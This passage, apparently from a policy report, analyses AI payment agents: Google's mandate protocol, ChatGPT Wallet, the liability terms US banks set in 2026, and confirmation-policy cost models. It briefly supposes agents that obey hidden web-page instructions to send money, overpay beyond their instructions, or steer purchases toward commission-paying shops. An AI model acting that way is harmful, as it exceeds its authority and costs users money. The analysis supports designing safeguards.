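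5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.

The mandates in this arrangement are "closed", meaning they cover one specific purchase. Both contain the hash of the shop's signed checkout, which ties them to each other and to the basket. Europe's dynamic linking ties an approval to an amount and a payee, but this hash also covers the goods.

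The hash also lets the payment firms confirm which purchase they are handling without receiving the basket. But it could reveal the basket's contents if they were easy to guess. If a shop sold only 500 products, a payment firm could compute the hash of every one-item basket and look for a match. The specification therefore requires shops to use a type of signature with a random element, so that identical baskets produce different hashes. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of the documentation for a shopping protocol that Google's was designed to work with, notes that version 0.2 is inconsistent about which signatures qualify.

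The user may sign with a personal key, or the company that provides the agent may sign for her. In the second variant, the company shows her the screen and signs with its own key after she approves, and the other firms accept this because they trust the company. One company may also fill several or all of the roles. If a customer later denied approving a purchase, that company would be relying on a signature it had produced itself.

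### Running shoes under $120 this week

The second arrangement uses "open" mandates, which AP2 defines as mandates not yet bound to a particular action. Suppose a man asks his agent to buy running shoes for under $120 this week. The agent turns the request into limits, and the separate screen shows them to him.

| Limit | What he signs on Monday | Mandate | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | One pair in size 9, from three named models | Checkout | Shop |
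| Seller | Either of two shops | Both | Shop, credential provider and card network |
| Amount | At most $119.99 | Payment | Credential provider and card network |
| Card | His debit card | Payment | Credential provider and card network |
| Time | Until midnight on Sunday | Both | Each firm that receives a mandate |

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* limits which goods the agent can buy and from which shops, and its *Payment Mandate* limits the payees, cards and amounts. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task. Each open mandate also includes the agent's public key, so another program can't use a stolen copy.

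At 2 a.m. on Thursday, one of the shops cuts the price of a listed model to $104, which comes to $112 with $8 delivery. The shop signs the checkout, and the agent signs two closed mandates with its own key while the man sleeps. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the purchase against his limits and issues a token. The agent then sends the shop the token and the open and closed checkout mandates. The shop checks the goods and starts the payment.

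The shop then signs a receipt for the checkout and sends it to the agent. The payment processor signs a second receipt, which goes to the agent, the credential provider and, if one is involved, the card network. If the shop or a payment firm refuses the purchase, it must return a receipt that states the error. The next table lists what should lead to a refusal.

| What happens | Who should refuse | Reason |
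|---|---|---|
| Delivery brings the total to $124 | Credential provider or card network | The total is above the maximum |
| The agent picks a fourth model at $95 | Shop | The model isn't on the signed list |
| The agent finds a listed model at a third shop | That shop and the credential provider | Neither mandate names the shop |
| The shop raises the price to $118 after the agent has signed for $112 | Shop | The basket no longer matches the hash, although $118 is within the limit |
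| The agent tries to pay the following Monday | Credential provider and shop | The mandates have expired |
| Another program presents a copy of the mandates | Any firm that checks them | The program can't sign with the agent's key |

After a refusal, the shop or the credential provider can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished basket himself. If the total is $124, the man might get a request on Thursday morning and decide that the shoes are worth the extra $4. The agent handles purchases within the limits without asking him.

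### Where the limits are weak

A dishonest shop can ignore the limit on goods, because only the shop checks it before the sale. The payment firms receive the hash but not the basket. They can still refuse a shop the man hasn't listed, so it makes sense to name the permitted sellers in the payment mandate as well. If a listed shop sold him the wrong shoes, the signed checkout would later show that the shop should have refused the sale. But somebody would have to retrieve that record, and the specification doesn't yet cover how long firms must keep mandates or how a bank would obtain them.

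A mandate can restrict the payment date, but enforcing that limit depends on careful programming because a purchase might arrive without a date. When the date is missing, FARIGATE's software treats the payment as due immediately and checks today's date. The company describes this as stricter than the standard developer kit, which implies that some software built with the kit would skip the check.

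A second pair is harder to catch, since another $112 payment would pass every check on goods, price and date. The specification forbids the agent to present an open mandate again until it has received a receipt rejecting the first attempt, but the rule only works if the agent follows it. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having fixed code examine each closed mandate before signing it. That is much safer than giving the AI model the key, which would let the model sign any number of purchases.

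Mandates meant for repeated use need a budget, the protocol's version of a cumulative limit. Without one, a mandate to spend up to $40 at a time on coffee beans would not cap the total.

The man does his own check on Monday, when he reads the limits the agent drew up. The specification leaves open how the agent works out what he wants, and signatures do not protect the agent's reasoning before anyone signs. If the agent misread "under $120" as a maximum of $210, the screen would show $210 and he would have to notice the mistake.

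### How the arrangements compare

| | ChatGPT Wallet | Google's protocol, user present | Google's protocol, user absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | Items, total and card | Finished basket and payment | Limits on both |
| When | Before each purchase | Before each purchase | Before the agent shops |
| Who chooses the final basket | Agent, then user | Agent, then user | Agent |
| What the record shows | What the user allowed the agent to buy | User approved this basket | User approved limits, agent chose a basket within them |
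| What the shop has to do | Recognise and admit the agent | Sign a checkout and verify a mandate | Also check the user's limits |

The last row may matter most for adoption. The Wallet's tokens work with existing checkouts, so a shop can accept one much as it accepts any card number. Google's protocol requires the shop to produce signed checkouts, verify mandates and return signed receipts, though it can pay a technology firm to do this. In return, the shop can prove which purchase the customer or agent signed for.

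### Is per-purchase approval just a faster checkout button?

Shlomit Wagman, founder of Integria AI and a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, criticises both designs. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". She thinks this approval requirement won't last and shouldn't.

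Google's specification partly supports her comparison, since it says an ordinary online checkout can often replace the mandates when the user approves the finished basket. But finding a rain jacket may take an hour and approving it 20 seconds, so an agent that does everything except the approval still saves the woman nearly all of the work. The criticism is stronger for purchases that can't wait, such as the man's shoes at two in the morning.

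OpenAI argues for approval partly because it leaves a record. A shop can point to the record if a customer wrongly denies placing an order, and a customer can point to it if the shop sends something else. Approval also lets the user check the exact goods and total before the purchase goes through. With an open mandate, a user buying shoes approves only a description in advance and may not see which pair he has bought until it arrives.

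How much the last look is worth depends on the user's catch rate, which was only 13.6% in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands. It also depends on what a mistake would cost and what the user would lose by waiting. Ignoring the few seconds it takes to approve, asking first is worthwhile when

c × p × L > q × S,

where c is her catch rate, p is the chance that the agent has chosen badly, L is the cost of a bad choice, q is the chance that the offer ends before she answers, and S is what she would have saved.

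Suppose one in ten of the agent's choices is bad, the user catches half of those when asked, and one offer in five ends before she replies. Returning shoes that don't fit costs $10, so asking saves an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × $10, or 50 cents. If the shoes are $30 off, waiting for her reply costs an average of 0.2 × $30, or $6, so the agent should buy them without asking. For a $400 nonrefundable flight at $60 below the usual fare, asking saves an average of $20 and waiting costs an average of $12, so the agent should ask.

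The answer for the flight changes if she barely reads the request. Asking her is worthwhile only if she catches at least 30% of the bad choices. If she catches 13.6%, asking saves $5.44 but still costs $12. These figures are invented, but they show why one rule for every purchase is likely to be wrong. Approval suits expensive purchases she can't return, provided she reads the screen, while signed limits suit cheap or returnable ones whose price may change overnight.

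### Permission and judgement

Wagman accepts that signed mandates are necessary but argues that a signature can't prove the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest. She says that authorising an agent to spend doesn't authorise it to judge. In her example, an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment and every company delivered what the agent ordered, but the holiday isn't the one the family asked for.

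Wagman is right that a spending limit would catch none of this, but better limits would catch much of it. The family could have signed limits that specified the dates and required checked bags. Wagman suggests conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Google's protocol lets companies define new kinds of limits if they specify what data each one needs and how to check it. A rule about refunds could work if airlines state in the signed checkout whether a ticket is refundable, and a limit on a hotel's distance from the beach could work if the checkout includes the hotel's location.

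That procedure requirement also limits what mandates can do. Fixed code can compare two dates, but it can't tell whether a hotel is charming or whether a tired family would rather pay $80 more to avoid a 5 a.m. flight. A mandate covers only what the family thought of beforehand, and they may not think to rule out early flights until they see one. Reviewing the purchase before it goes through would let them object.

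Neither design deals with an agent that has a conflict of interest. OpenAI isn't taking a cut of Wallet purchases for now, but Wagman warns that a platform might later earn money from shops through fees, paid placement or advertising. Suppose an agent whose maker earns a commission buys the man's shoes for $119 from one listed shop when the other sells them for $89. The purchase meets every limit. Per-purchase approval might not help either, because the screen would show him only the $119 pair. Wagman proposes enforceable standards for whose interests an agent serves, along with disclosure of paid influence. A simpler partial remedy would be for the approval screen to list the best alternatives the agent found, although the list would come from the same agent.

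When a purchase exceeds what the user allowed, mandates give better evidence than a card statement. The statement shows that the man paid a shop $112, while the mandates and receipts together show the limits he signed, the basket the agent chose and which firms accepted it. If the shoes were on his list and under his maximum, the records also show that the agent stayed within its permission, even if he dislikes the shoes.

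### Budgets that no single firm can see

A cumulative limit is harder to enforce across companies than inside one account. Suppose a small firm lets its agent spend $300 a month on office supplies, using two cards in different digital wallets. If the agent spends $200 on each card, the total is $400, but each wallet provider has a record of only $200 and so has no reason to decline the payments.

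EMVCo, the technical body behind the standards for chip cards, released a draft framework for agent payments by card on 1 September 2026 and invited comments until the end of that month (EMVCo, 2026). The draft focuses on cases where a consumer's permission has to last over time, including recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and what happens after a sale. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where payment firms could register, look up and update what a consumer has authorised.

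In the office-supplies example, the second wallet could check the shared record before paying, find that $200 of the $300 had already been used, and reject another $200 payment. As with a limit on a single account, the money would have to be reserved in the record before each payment.

EMVCo says the service would supplement signed records and help firms interpret them consistently. The service could conflict somewhat with Google's privacy rule, under which the agent shows each firm only the limits that firm needs to check. A shared record is useful because several firms can consult it, so its designers will have to decide how much of the consumer's instructions each firm may read.

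The framework is an early technical consultation, and no company has to adopt Intent Services, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. The article adds that EMVCo's direction is likely to matter because its specifications support core parts of the world's card system. A related draft from EMVCo (2026), published in June, covers the data format for digital credentials that would authenticate card payments.

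EMVCo is working with several other standards bodies, including the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that develops passkeys to replace passwords. FARIGATE's vendor documentation describes Google's protocol as a contribution to the alliance. This documentation is weak evidence of a contribution, and it doesn't show that the alliance has adopted the protocol as a finished standard.

### Shops that turn agents away

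Neither design works with a seller that refuses agents. Steele reports that United Airlines announced in the week of the Wallet's launch that it would restrict agents' access to its site, including indirect access through travel agencies. Amazon had already blocked Meta's shopping assistant.

Other shops may block agents by accident. Retailers have spent years tuning their defences against automated buying, and their fraud software may decline a legitimate purchase because a program made it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) acknowledges that payment and risk systems will need to change to recognise such purchases. In its guide for businesses, OpenAI asks them to configure their firewalls for Web Bot Auth, a method of verifying signed requests from software. It is also working with fraud-detection firms such as Forter and Riskified.

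A shop can wrongly decline a purchase even after a person has confirmed it. The woman may approve the order for her rain jacket with a fingerprint and still have it declined because the shop's software can't tell that a person approved it. EMVCo may later develop a marker to show that an agent took part in a payment, along with a way to identify the agent. These would help a bank distinguish an approved agent from a thief's program. They would also make it possible to count agents' card payments in the official statistics, which can't be done now.

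### What shoppers say they would delegate

In a survey by PYMNTS's research arm, 56% of consumers said they would let an AI agent search for and compare products, while 37%, about a third fewer, would let it authorise payments (*EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026).

Other surveys found less support for full delegation. In one that Shimizu and colleagues cite, only about one in ten people would let an agent complete a purchase by itself. In another, which Mills commissioned, 20% would use an AI that acts alone.

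These results don't necessarily conflict, because the questions differ. Someone might let an agent "authorise payments" assuming she would still see each one first. None of the three surveys appears to have included a question about an arrangement like the man's, with named shops, a maximum price and a deadline. A person who would never let software "complete a purchase by itself" might be happy to let it buy one of three pairs of shoes for less than $120.

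Surveys also measure what people think they would do. If OpenAI introduces spending limits, it can see how many Wallet users set them, how high they set them, and whether they return to approving each transaction after a bad purchase. The first users' behavior will be a poor guide to everyone else's, because they already pay for an AI subscription and chose to give an agent access to their card.

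## American banks' 2026 terms: who pays when an agent errs

Some agents log in to the owner's bank account with her username and password instead of paying through a product like ChatGPT Wallet. In October and November 2026, several of the largest American banks restricted such agents or said that customers would bear the losses the agents cause, in some cases even after a hack. Federal law overrides part of those terms for consumers, but it protects them much less when their own agent makes a mistake.

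### What the banks changed

Meta launched a personal AI assistant called Muse in September. Banks have since found agents operating in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes how three banks responded in October. JPMorgan Chase announced on its quarterly results call that it would block outside agents until it had built its own tools to protect customers. Bank of America limited agents' access to deposits. Citi said it did not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers could still give some data-sharing firms read-only access.

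The banks then addressed losses. *Bankerna*, by the Swedish journalist Colliander (2026), and *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, by the Korean journalist 송 (2026), give the dates and contents of the new terms, based partly on other news reports.

| Bank | Date | What it told customers |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 October | No third party may log in as the customer, who bears all losses if she lets an outside AI in |
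| Bank of America | 27 October | Do not share bank passwords with AI agents |
| Citi | Week of 16 November | The customer answers for the agent, and for anyone who gets her log-in through it |
| PNC | 18 November | The customer answers for outside agents she lets in |
| Citizens | Week of 16 November | The customer answers for everything an AI assistant does (by email) |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | An agent's instructions count as the customer's own |

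Citi's terms place the most responsibility on the customer. According to 송, a customer who gives an agent her log-in authorises everything it does, even when it misunderstands her or exceeds what she allowed. If the log-in leaks, she also authorises whatever the thief does with it. Citi accepts no duty to check the agent's actions against her instructions. The new terms don't apply to Citi's own AI agents, according to a TechCrunch report that Colliander cites.

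Wells Fargo had a similar rule for human representatives before it added one for AI agents. The version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May makes the customer responsible for all transactions by her representatives, "including those you did not want or intend", and defines a representative as a person. The November version added a section on AI agents, and Colliander reports that it also requires the customer to withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that she did and produce it if the bank asks. The bank explains that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it can't see them do it.

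Under the May agreement, an account's two-signature requirement also doesn't apply to electronic transfers, so any one representative can make them alone. If a couple set up a joint account so that both must sign large cheques, and one of them gave an agent access, the requirement wouldn't protect them against the agent's transfers.

### Fraud, liability and cheap deposits

Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that a person should approve money leaving an account. It said its limits would stay until it had worked out who is liable for payments an AI authorises. It was also working with agent providers to prevent customers from being unable to trace money an agent has moved. A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their log-ins.

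Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites a calculation by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. American checking accounts pay an average of 0.1% interest, while an agent could move a household's spare cash to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the household would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings.

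A bank could have both motives. Citi's exception for its own agents fits either one, because a bank can supervise an agent it built and can also keep it from recommending a competitor. Citi's read-only access counts slightly against the deposit motive, since an agent that can read a balance can tell the customer where she would earn more. Transfers to a savings account in the customer's own name at another bank would be a better test. They carry less risk of theft than payments to strangers, provided the receiving bank confirms the name. A bank worried mainly about fraud should be willing to let an agent prepare these transfers for the customer's approval, and a bank that refused would probably be protecting its deposits.

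### What federal law says about unauthorised transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects consumers who pay electronically from a bank account, including by debit card. Its detailed rules, in Regulation E, cover most app and online transfers but generally not wires. They don't protect businesses, whose transfers fall under Article 4A.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if three things are true:

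- A person other than the customer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The customer received no benefit from it.

There is an exception if the customer gave someone her "access device" (a card, code or log-in). That person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The regulation's official interpretation applies this even when the person exceeds her instructions. For example, a woman who lends her brother her debit card to withdraw $40 has no claim against the bank if he withdraws $400.

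For transfers that do count as unauthorised, her maximum loss depends on how quickly she reports the problem.

| When she reports a lost or stolen card or log-in | Most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning about it | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the first theft | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500, plus any later thefts that a timely report would have prevented |

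Suppose she learns on Monday that a thief has her log-in. He takes $300 that night and $2,000 on Thursday. If she calls the bank on Wednesday, she loses at most $50 and the bank can block the second theft. If she waits until Friday, she can lose $500. Many banks and card networks promise to waive these amounts, but usually only for payments they agree were unauthorised.

A bank can't increase these limits by contract. The Act voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, and the official interpretation rules out higher liability even for a customer who wrote her PIN on her card. In a lawsuit, the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

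Citi's term about leaked log-ins therefore looks hard to enforce against a consumer. If a thief takes her password from an AI company's server and logs in himself, he has no authority to act for her, and she never gave him access. The bank could argue that its contract only defines what she has authorised, but the statute already defines an unauthorised transfer. A contract that treats theft as authorisation would take away the same right as an explicit waiver.

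Citi, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan seem to have anticipated this, since their terms all make some allowance for applicable law. The terms may still leave losses with businesses, which Regulation E doesn't protect, and with consumers who read the terms and never file a claim.

Wells Fargo's demand for proof that the customer disconnected the agent raises a similar problem. Under Regulation E, a customer can end the exception by phoning the bank to say that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. If a bank ignored her call because she couldn't prove she had also disconnected the agent, it would be adding a condition that isn't in the regulation. However, if she disconnects the agent without telling the bank, she probably remains liable for any payments it keeps making. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens to a customer in roughly that position who can prove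 she ordered the agent to stop. Regulation E protects that customer only if the bank also knew she had withdrawn her authorisation.

### Can software be the "person" who was given access?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so software doesn't count. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law on acting for others, likewise treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The exception for people given access might therefore seem not to apply to an AI agent, which would mean the bank must refund the agent's mistakes.

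That argument has a flaw, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a *person* other than the customer initiated it. If the agent is merely her tool, she initiated the transfer herself, even if the agent made a mistake. A court could instead treat the company that runs the agent as the person who initiated the payment, but then the exception would apply because she gave that company her log-in.

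| Who a court thinks initiated the payment | If the agent exceeded her instructions | If an outsider manipulated the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The customer, using a tool | She pays | She probably pays |
| The AI company she gave access to | She pays until she tells the bank | She probably pays until she tells the bank |
| The outsider | Does not apply | The bank pays, apart from her $50 or $500 |

The customer therefore bears the loss from an agent's own mistakes whether or not software counts as a person. It is harder to say who initiated a payment when a fraudster planted instructions in something the agent read. The customer can argue that the fraudster made the payment through her software, much as a burglar might use her computer, while the bank can argue that the software acted under access she had granted.

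Colliander notes that no court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent counts as someone given access. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, has warned that the limit on consumers' liability may not apply when agents are involved. Its members would benefit from that reading, but the official interpretation's rule about people who exceed their authority supports it. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer law and perhaps lead to litigation.

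Even then, public rulings may be slow. Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration and waives class actions, so many customers could win or lose without setting a precedent. Regulators could settle the matter sooner. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) says they are reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies treat customers unfairly.

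### Credit cards

A different law, the Truth in Lending Act, covers credit cards. It limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, even if the cardholder reports it late. The issuer must prove that the use was authorised.

However, the definition of unauthorised use is narrower. The person using the card must lack actual, implied *and* apparent authority. Actual authority is what the cardholder permitted. Apparent authority exists when her conduct gives others good reason to believe someone may act for her, whatever she told that person in private.

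In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company gave a fuel credit card to an employee of the firm that managed its jet. He was supposed to buy fuel only for certain flights, but he also charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. The Second Circuit held the company liable because handing over the card had given him apparent authority to use it. The fuel sellers had no way to know about the restriction. A shop that receives a valid card number from a shopper's AI agent is in much the same position.

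Credit cards also have the advantage that the customer can dispute even a purchase she authorised. If goods don't arrive, or differ from what the shop agreed to deliver, she can report a billing error within 60 days of the statement and withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. A debit card customer may get a similar result through a chargeback, but that depends largely on network rules, and the money has already left her account. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that the different grounds for disputing credit and debit card purchases came up at a November banking conference.

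### A hacked agent

Suppose a thief steals a woman's bank log-in from the company that runs her agent and sends himself $4,000. If she reports it promptly, her bank will probably have to refund all but $50, regardless of its terms. If he steals her credit card number instead, the issuer must remove all but at most $50 of the charge and may recover the money from the shop. These are the safest predictions here, because the thief is clearly an outsider and the law on stolen cards and passwords long predates AI agents.

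Suppose instead that the thief never gets her log-in but hides text on a web page that causes her agent to send him $4,000. If the agent pays by bank transfer, either she or the bank could bear the loss, for the reasons already given. Her prospects are somewhat better if it pays by credit card. The issuer can argue that she gave the agent apparent authority by giving it her card, but if the thief posed as a shop, she can also complain that nothing arrived.

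### An agent that exceeds its instructions

A homeowner tells his agent to pay a roofer a $500 deposit. The agent reads the whole invoice and pays $5,000.

If the agent pays by bank transfer, the customer probably can't recover the extra $4,500 from his bank. He gave the agent access, and the official interpretation puts the risk of exceeded authority on the customer. The payment also reduced his future bill, so the bank could argue that he benefited from it. The result is probably the same if the agent pays by credit card, because the roofer had no reason to doubt its authority. Either way, the customer can ask the roofer to return money that wasn't yet due, as Citibank did with Revlon's lenders. If the roofer has gone bankrupt, that claim may be worth little.

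Lawyers can be fairly confident of this by analogy with human helpers, but the analogy is imperfect. If the homeowner had given the agent a payment token limited to $500 instead of his log-in, he could argue that he never gave it the means to pay $5,000. A bank that let the larger payment through would then have made an error that Regulation E requires it to correct.

### An agent that follows a vague instruction badly

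A man asks his agent to buy his brother "something nice" for his birthday. The agent spends $260 on a nonrefundable cooking class in a city the brother left last year.

He pays, whether the agent used his bank account or his credit card. He authorised a gift and left the choice to the agent, so the purchase was within its authority. He can dispute the charge if the cooking school cancels the class, but not because the gift was a poor choice. This is the clearest of the three outcomes and the loss he could most easily have avoided, by adding a sentence to his instructions or checking the purchase first.

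State laws on electronic contracts support the same conclusion. In most states, software can make a binding purchase that no person has reviewed. These states also let an individual cancel some purchases made through her own error if the shop's software gave her no chance to correct it. That gives shops a reason to show a confirmation page. But the rule was written for a person who mistypes a quantity, and it doesn't obviously cover a mistake by the buyer's agent.

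In all of these cases, a customer left with the loss might sue the AI company. The outcome would depend on the company's contract and state law, so it is much less predictable than a refund under Regulation E.

### What a recorded confirmation would prove

If the homeowner approves $5,000 in his bank's app, he has almost no chance of winning a dispute with the bank. The record shows that he initiated the payment, even if he was tired and misread the amount as $500. In Britain, someone tricked by a fraudster into approving a transfer may still get a refund, but Regulation E generally gives American consumers no comparable right.

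The same record could help him if the amounts differ, for example if it shows that he approved $500 and the agent then sent $5,000. If his bank accepts payments only after approval in its own app, the bank has plainly made a mistake. If he gave his approval only in the agent's app, the record is evidence against the AI company but probably not against the bank, which received a valid log-in and never saw the $500 limit.

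Bank of America's preference for human approval could therefore protect customers as well as the bank, provided the bank collects the approval itself. If an agent cannot send money alone, it is much harder to argue that the customer has "given access" to it, so a payment without the customer's approval would look like any other unauthorised transfer. But customers almost certainly bear the loss whenever they approve a bad payment. That risk is not small, because most people in the Claude Code study approved a clearly dangerous request.

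### Making the party who can prevent the loss pay for it

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the loss whenever doing so costs less than the harm.

Suppose an AI company's million customers lose $8 million a year because their agents obey instructions planted in hidden text. The company could prevent half of those losses with a $2 million filter. The customers could instead spend ten minutes a month checking what their agents have read, but at $20 an hour, this would cost them $40 million a year to save at most $8 million. The company will buy the filter if it bears the losses, but it has little direct reason to do so if the customers bear them, because few customers can tell in advance which agents are easy to fool.

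The same reasoning gives a different answer for the cooking class, because the man can easily describe what his brother likes and no AI company can reliably guess it. The receiving bank is best placed to prevent losses from payments to mule accounts.

The banks' new terms put all of these losses on the customer. Banks have a reasonable argument for part of this, since they often can't see what the customer told her agent. Their claim that they have no practical way to help is less persuasive. Wells Fargo already offers separate log-ins for human helpers, limited to viewing an account or making specified transactions. Similar log-ins for agents would let a customer give her agent limited access without sharing her password.

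A New York enforcement attorney proposed at the November conference that AI companies should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. This would fit the homeowner's case well, because his instruction was clear and the AI company could have added a fixed check on the amount much more easily than thousands of customers could each watch for the error.

Under the proposal, an AI company might ask customers to approve every trivial payment so that it could blame them for errors, which could cause confirmation fatigue. A rule could discourage this by counting an approval only if the screen showed the fact that was wrong, such as the new account number or the $5,000. Small AI companies might be unable to pay, so they would need insurance or a larger firm to guarantee payment. A customer who knew that somebody else would pay might write careless instructions, although she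 would still pay for losses caused by vague ones.

### What happened when card networks moved the loss

The United States has tried something like this with chip cards. A magnetic stripe holds the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so copied data is far less useful. But American shops were slow to buy chip readers, partly because the card issuer usually paid for counterfeit purchases in stores.

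In October 2015 the main card networks changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud. If a thief used a counterfeit of a chip card at a shop that couldn't read chips, the shop or its bank generally paid instead of the issuer. If the shop had a chip reader but the issuer had not put a chip on the card, the issuer still paid. The change didn't apply to petrol pumps, which were expensive to replace, until 2021.

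Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. This is good evidence that chips stop counterfeits, but weaker evidence of the liability rule's effect, because some shops would have upgraded anyway. The figure also excludes shops that didn't upgrade and every other kind of fraud.

The Federal Reserve's study of payments fraud from 2012 to 2016 gives a fuller picture of the first year.

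| Card fraud in the United States | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Remote, mostly online | $3.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Total | $7.1 billion | $7.5 billion |

In-person fraud fell by about a fifth, but remote fraud rose by about a third, so the total went up. Chips don't protect purchases made by typing a card number into a website, so thieves who could no longer use counterfeit cards had good reason to move online. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so some of the increase would have happened without chips. The total might have been higher if shops had kept using magnetic stripes.

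The networks had two advantages that a rule for agents would lack. Everyone knew which device prevented counterfeits, and a payment record showed whether the shop had used it. Signed mandates could provide similar evidence. A shop or bank that accepted an agent's payment without checking the mandate would bear the loss. The AI company would pay if its agent asked for more than the mandate allowed and the payment still went through. The customer would normally bear the loss on payments within the limits. AI companies would then benefit from persuading customers to sign very broad limits, so regulators would have to watch the default settings.

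The rule would also need to cover agents that log in with a customer's password. If it applied only to payments with mandates, thieves could switch to payments without them, as card thieves switched after 2015 to payments the new check didn't cover.

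## A worked confirmation policy for an agent that pays bills

In this invented example, a firm's AI agent pays 400 genuine bills a month by bank transfer. Of these, 80 are for more than $1,000, and 40 go to suppliers the firm has never paid before, one bill each. One month, two fraudsters also get the agent to add them as new payees. One sends a false invoice for $9,000, and the other sends ten for $900 each. If nobody stops the payments, the firm loses $18,000.

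The owner can refuse any payment the software asks her to approve, and a refusal blocks that payee from then on. Her catch rate has to come from Anthropic's study of dangerous commands. If every payment needs her approval, the calculations use 5%, the study's rate late in long sessions. If requests are less frequent, they use 17%, the rate early in those sessions. Nobody knows how close these rates are to the rates for invoices.

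### Four policies in one bad month

Suppose the owner approves every payment. The $9,000 invoice reaches her once, and refusing it 5% of the time saves an average of $450. She gets up to ten chances to stop the other fraudster. His first payment goes through with probability 0.95, his second only if she misses both, with probability 0.95², and so on. On average he collects

$900 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰) = $900 × 7.624 = $6,862,

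which means her reviews save $2,138 of his $9,000. The total saving is about $2,590, for up to 411 requests.

If only payments over $1,000 need her approval, she gets 81 requests and doesn't see the $900 payments. One of the requests is for the $9,000 invoice. She has a 17% chance of catching it, which saves $1,530 on average.

If she approves the first payment to each new payee, she gets 42 requests, including both frauds. Refusing the first $900 payment blocks the nine after it, so each fraud she catches saves $9,000. The average saving is 0.17 × $18,000, or $3,060.

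The fourth policy depends much less on her attention. The software caps total payments to each new payee at $1,000 until someone has checked the payee's details by call-back. The $9,000 invoice exceeds the cap, so no money leaves. The first $900 payment goes out, but the second would bring the total to $1,800, so the software holds it. If call-backs catch every fraud, the firm loses $900 and saves $17,100. If they wrongly clear a fraud one time in five, the average saving is 0.8 × $17,100, or $13,680.

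The number of calls depends on how much the new suppliers bill. If one in five sends a bill for more than $1,000, the same share as among the firm's bills overall, the cap leads to eight calls about genuine suppliers and two about frauds. Suppliers with smaller bills also need a call when their bills reach $1,000 in total, but each supplier needs only one call.

The table prices an approval at $2 of staff time and a call at $10, as in the earlier examples.

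| Policy | Requests or calls | Average saving | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every payment | Up to 411 requests | $2,590 | Up to $822 |
| Approve payments over $1,000 | 81 requests | $1,530 | $162 |
| Approve first payment to each new payee | 42 requests | $3,060 | $84 |
| Cap new payees until a call-back succeeds | About 10 calls | $13,680 to $17,100 | About $100 |

### How much depends on the borrowed catch rates

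Requiring approval for new payees saves c × $18,000, where c is the share of frauds the approver catches. To save as much as the cap, the approver must catch 95% of frauds if call-backs never fail, or 76% if call-backs wrongly clear one fraud in five. If the approver catches 17%, the cap saves more unless call-backs wrongly clear about 82% of frauds.

Volunteers who used the fullest display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues happened to reach the same rate, 76%. But only 20 people used that display, and an owner who sees no frauds in most months is unlikely to do as well.

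The ranking of the other three policies is much less certain. Approving every payment would save more than approving new payees if the catch rate for frequent requests were just over 6% instead of 5%. If the catch rate stayed at 17% no matter how many requests she got, approving every payment would save about $6,820.

The calculation may also overstate that policy's savings, because it treats the ten $900 requests as ten independent chances to catch the problem. An owner who has approved one invoice from a supplier has some reason to approve the next, because it looks familiar. If she always repeated her first decision, reviewing every payment would save only 5% of $18,000, or $900. With independent reviews, she would need a catch rate of 59% on each one to match the $13,680 saved by the cap.

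### Staff time, late payments and blocked suppliers

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American bookkeeping clerk earned $50,670 a year in May 2025, or about $24 an hour for full-time work. At that wage, $2 pays for five minutes of a clerk's time and $10 pays for about 25 minutes. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically decided in under 40 seconds, but an owner who looks up the original order will need longer.

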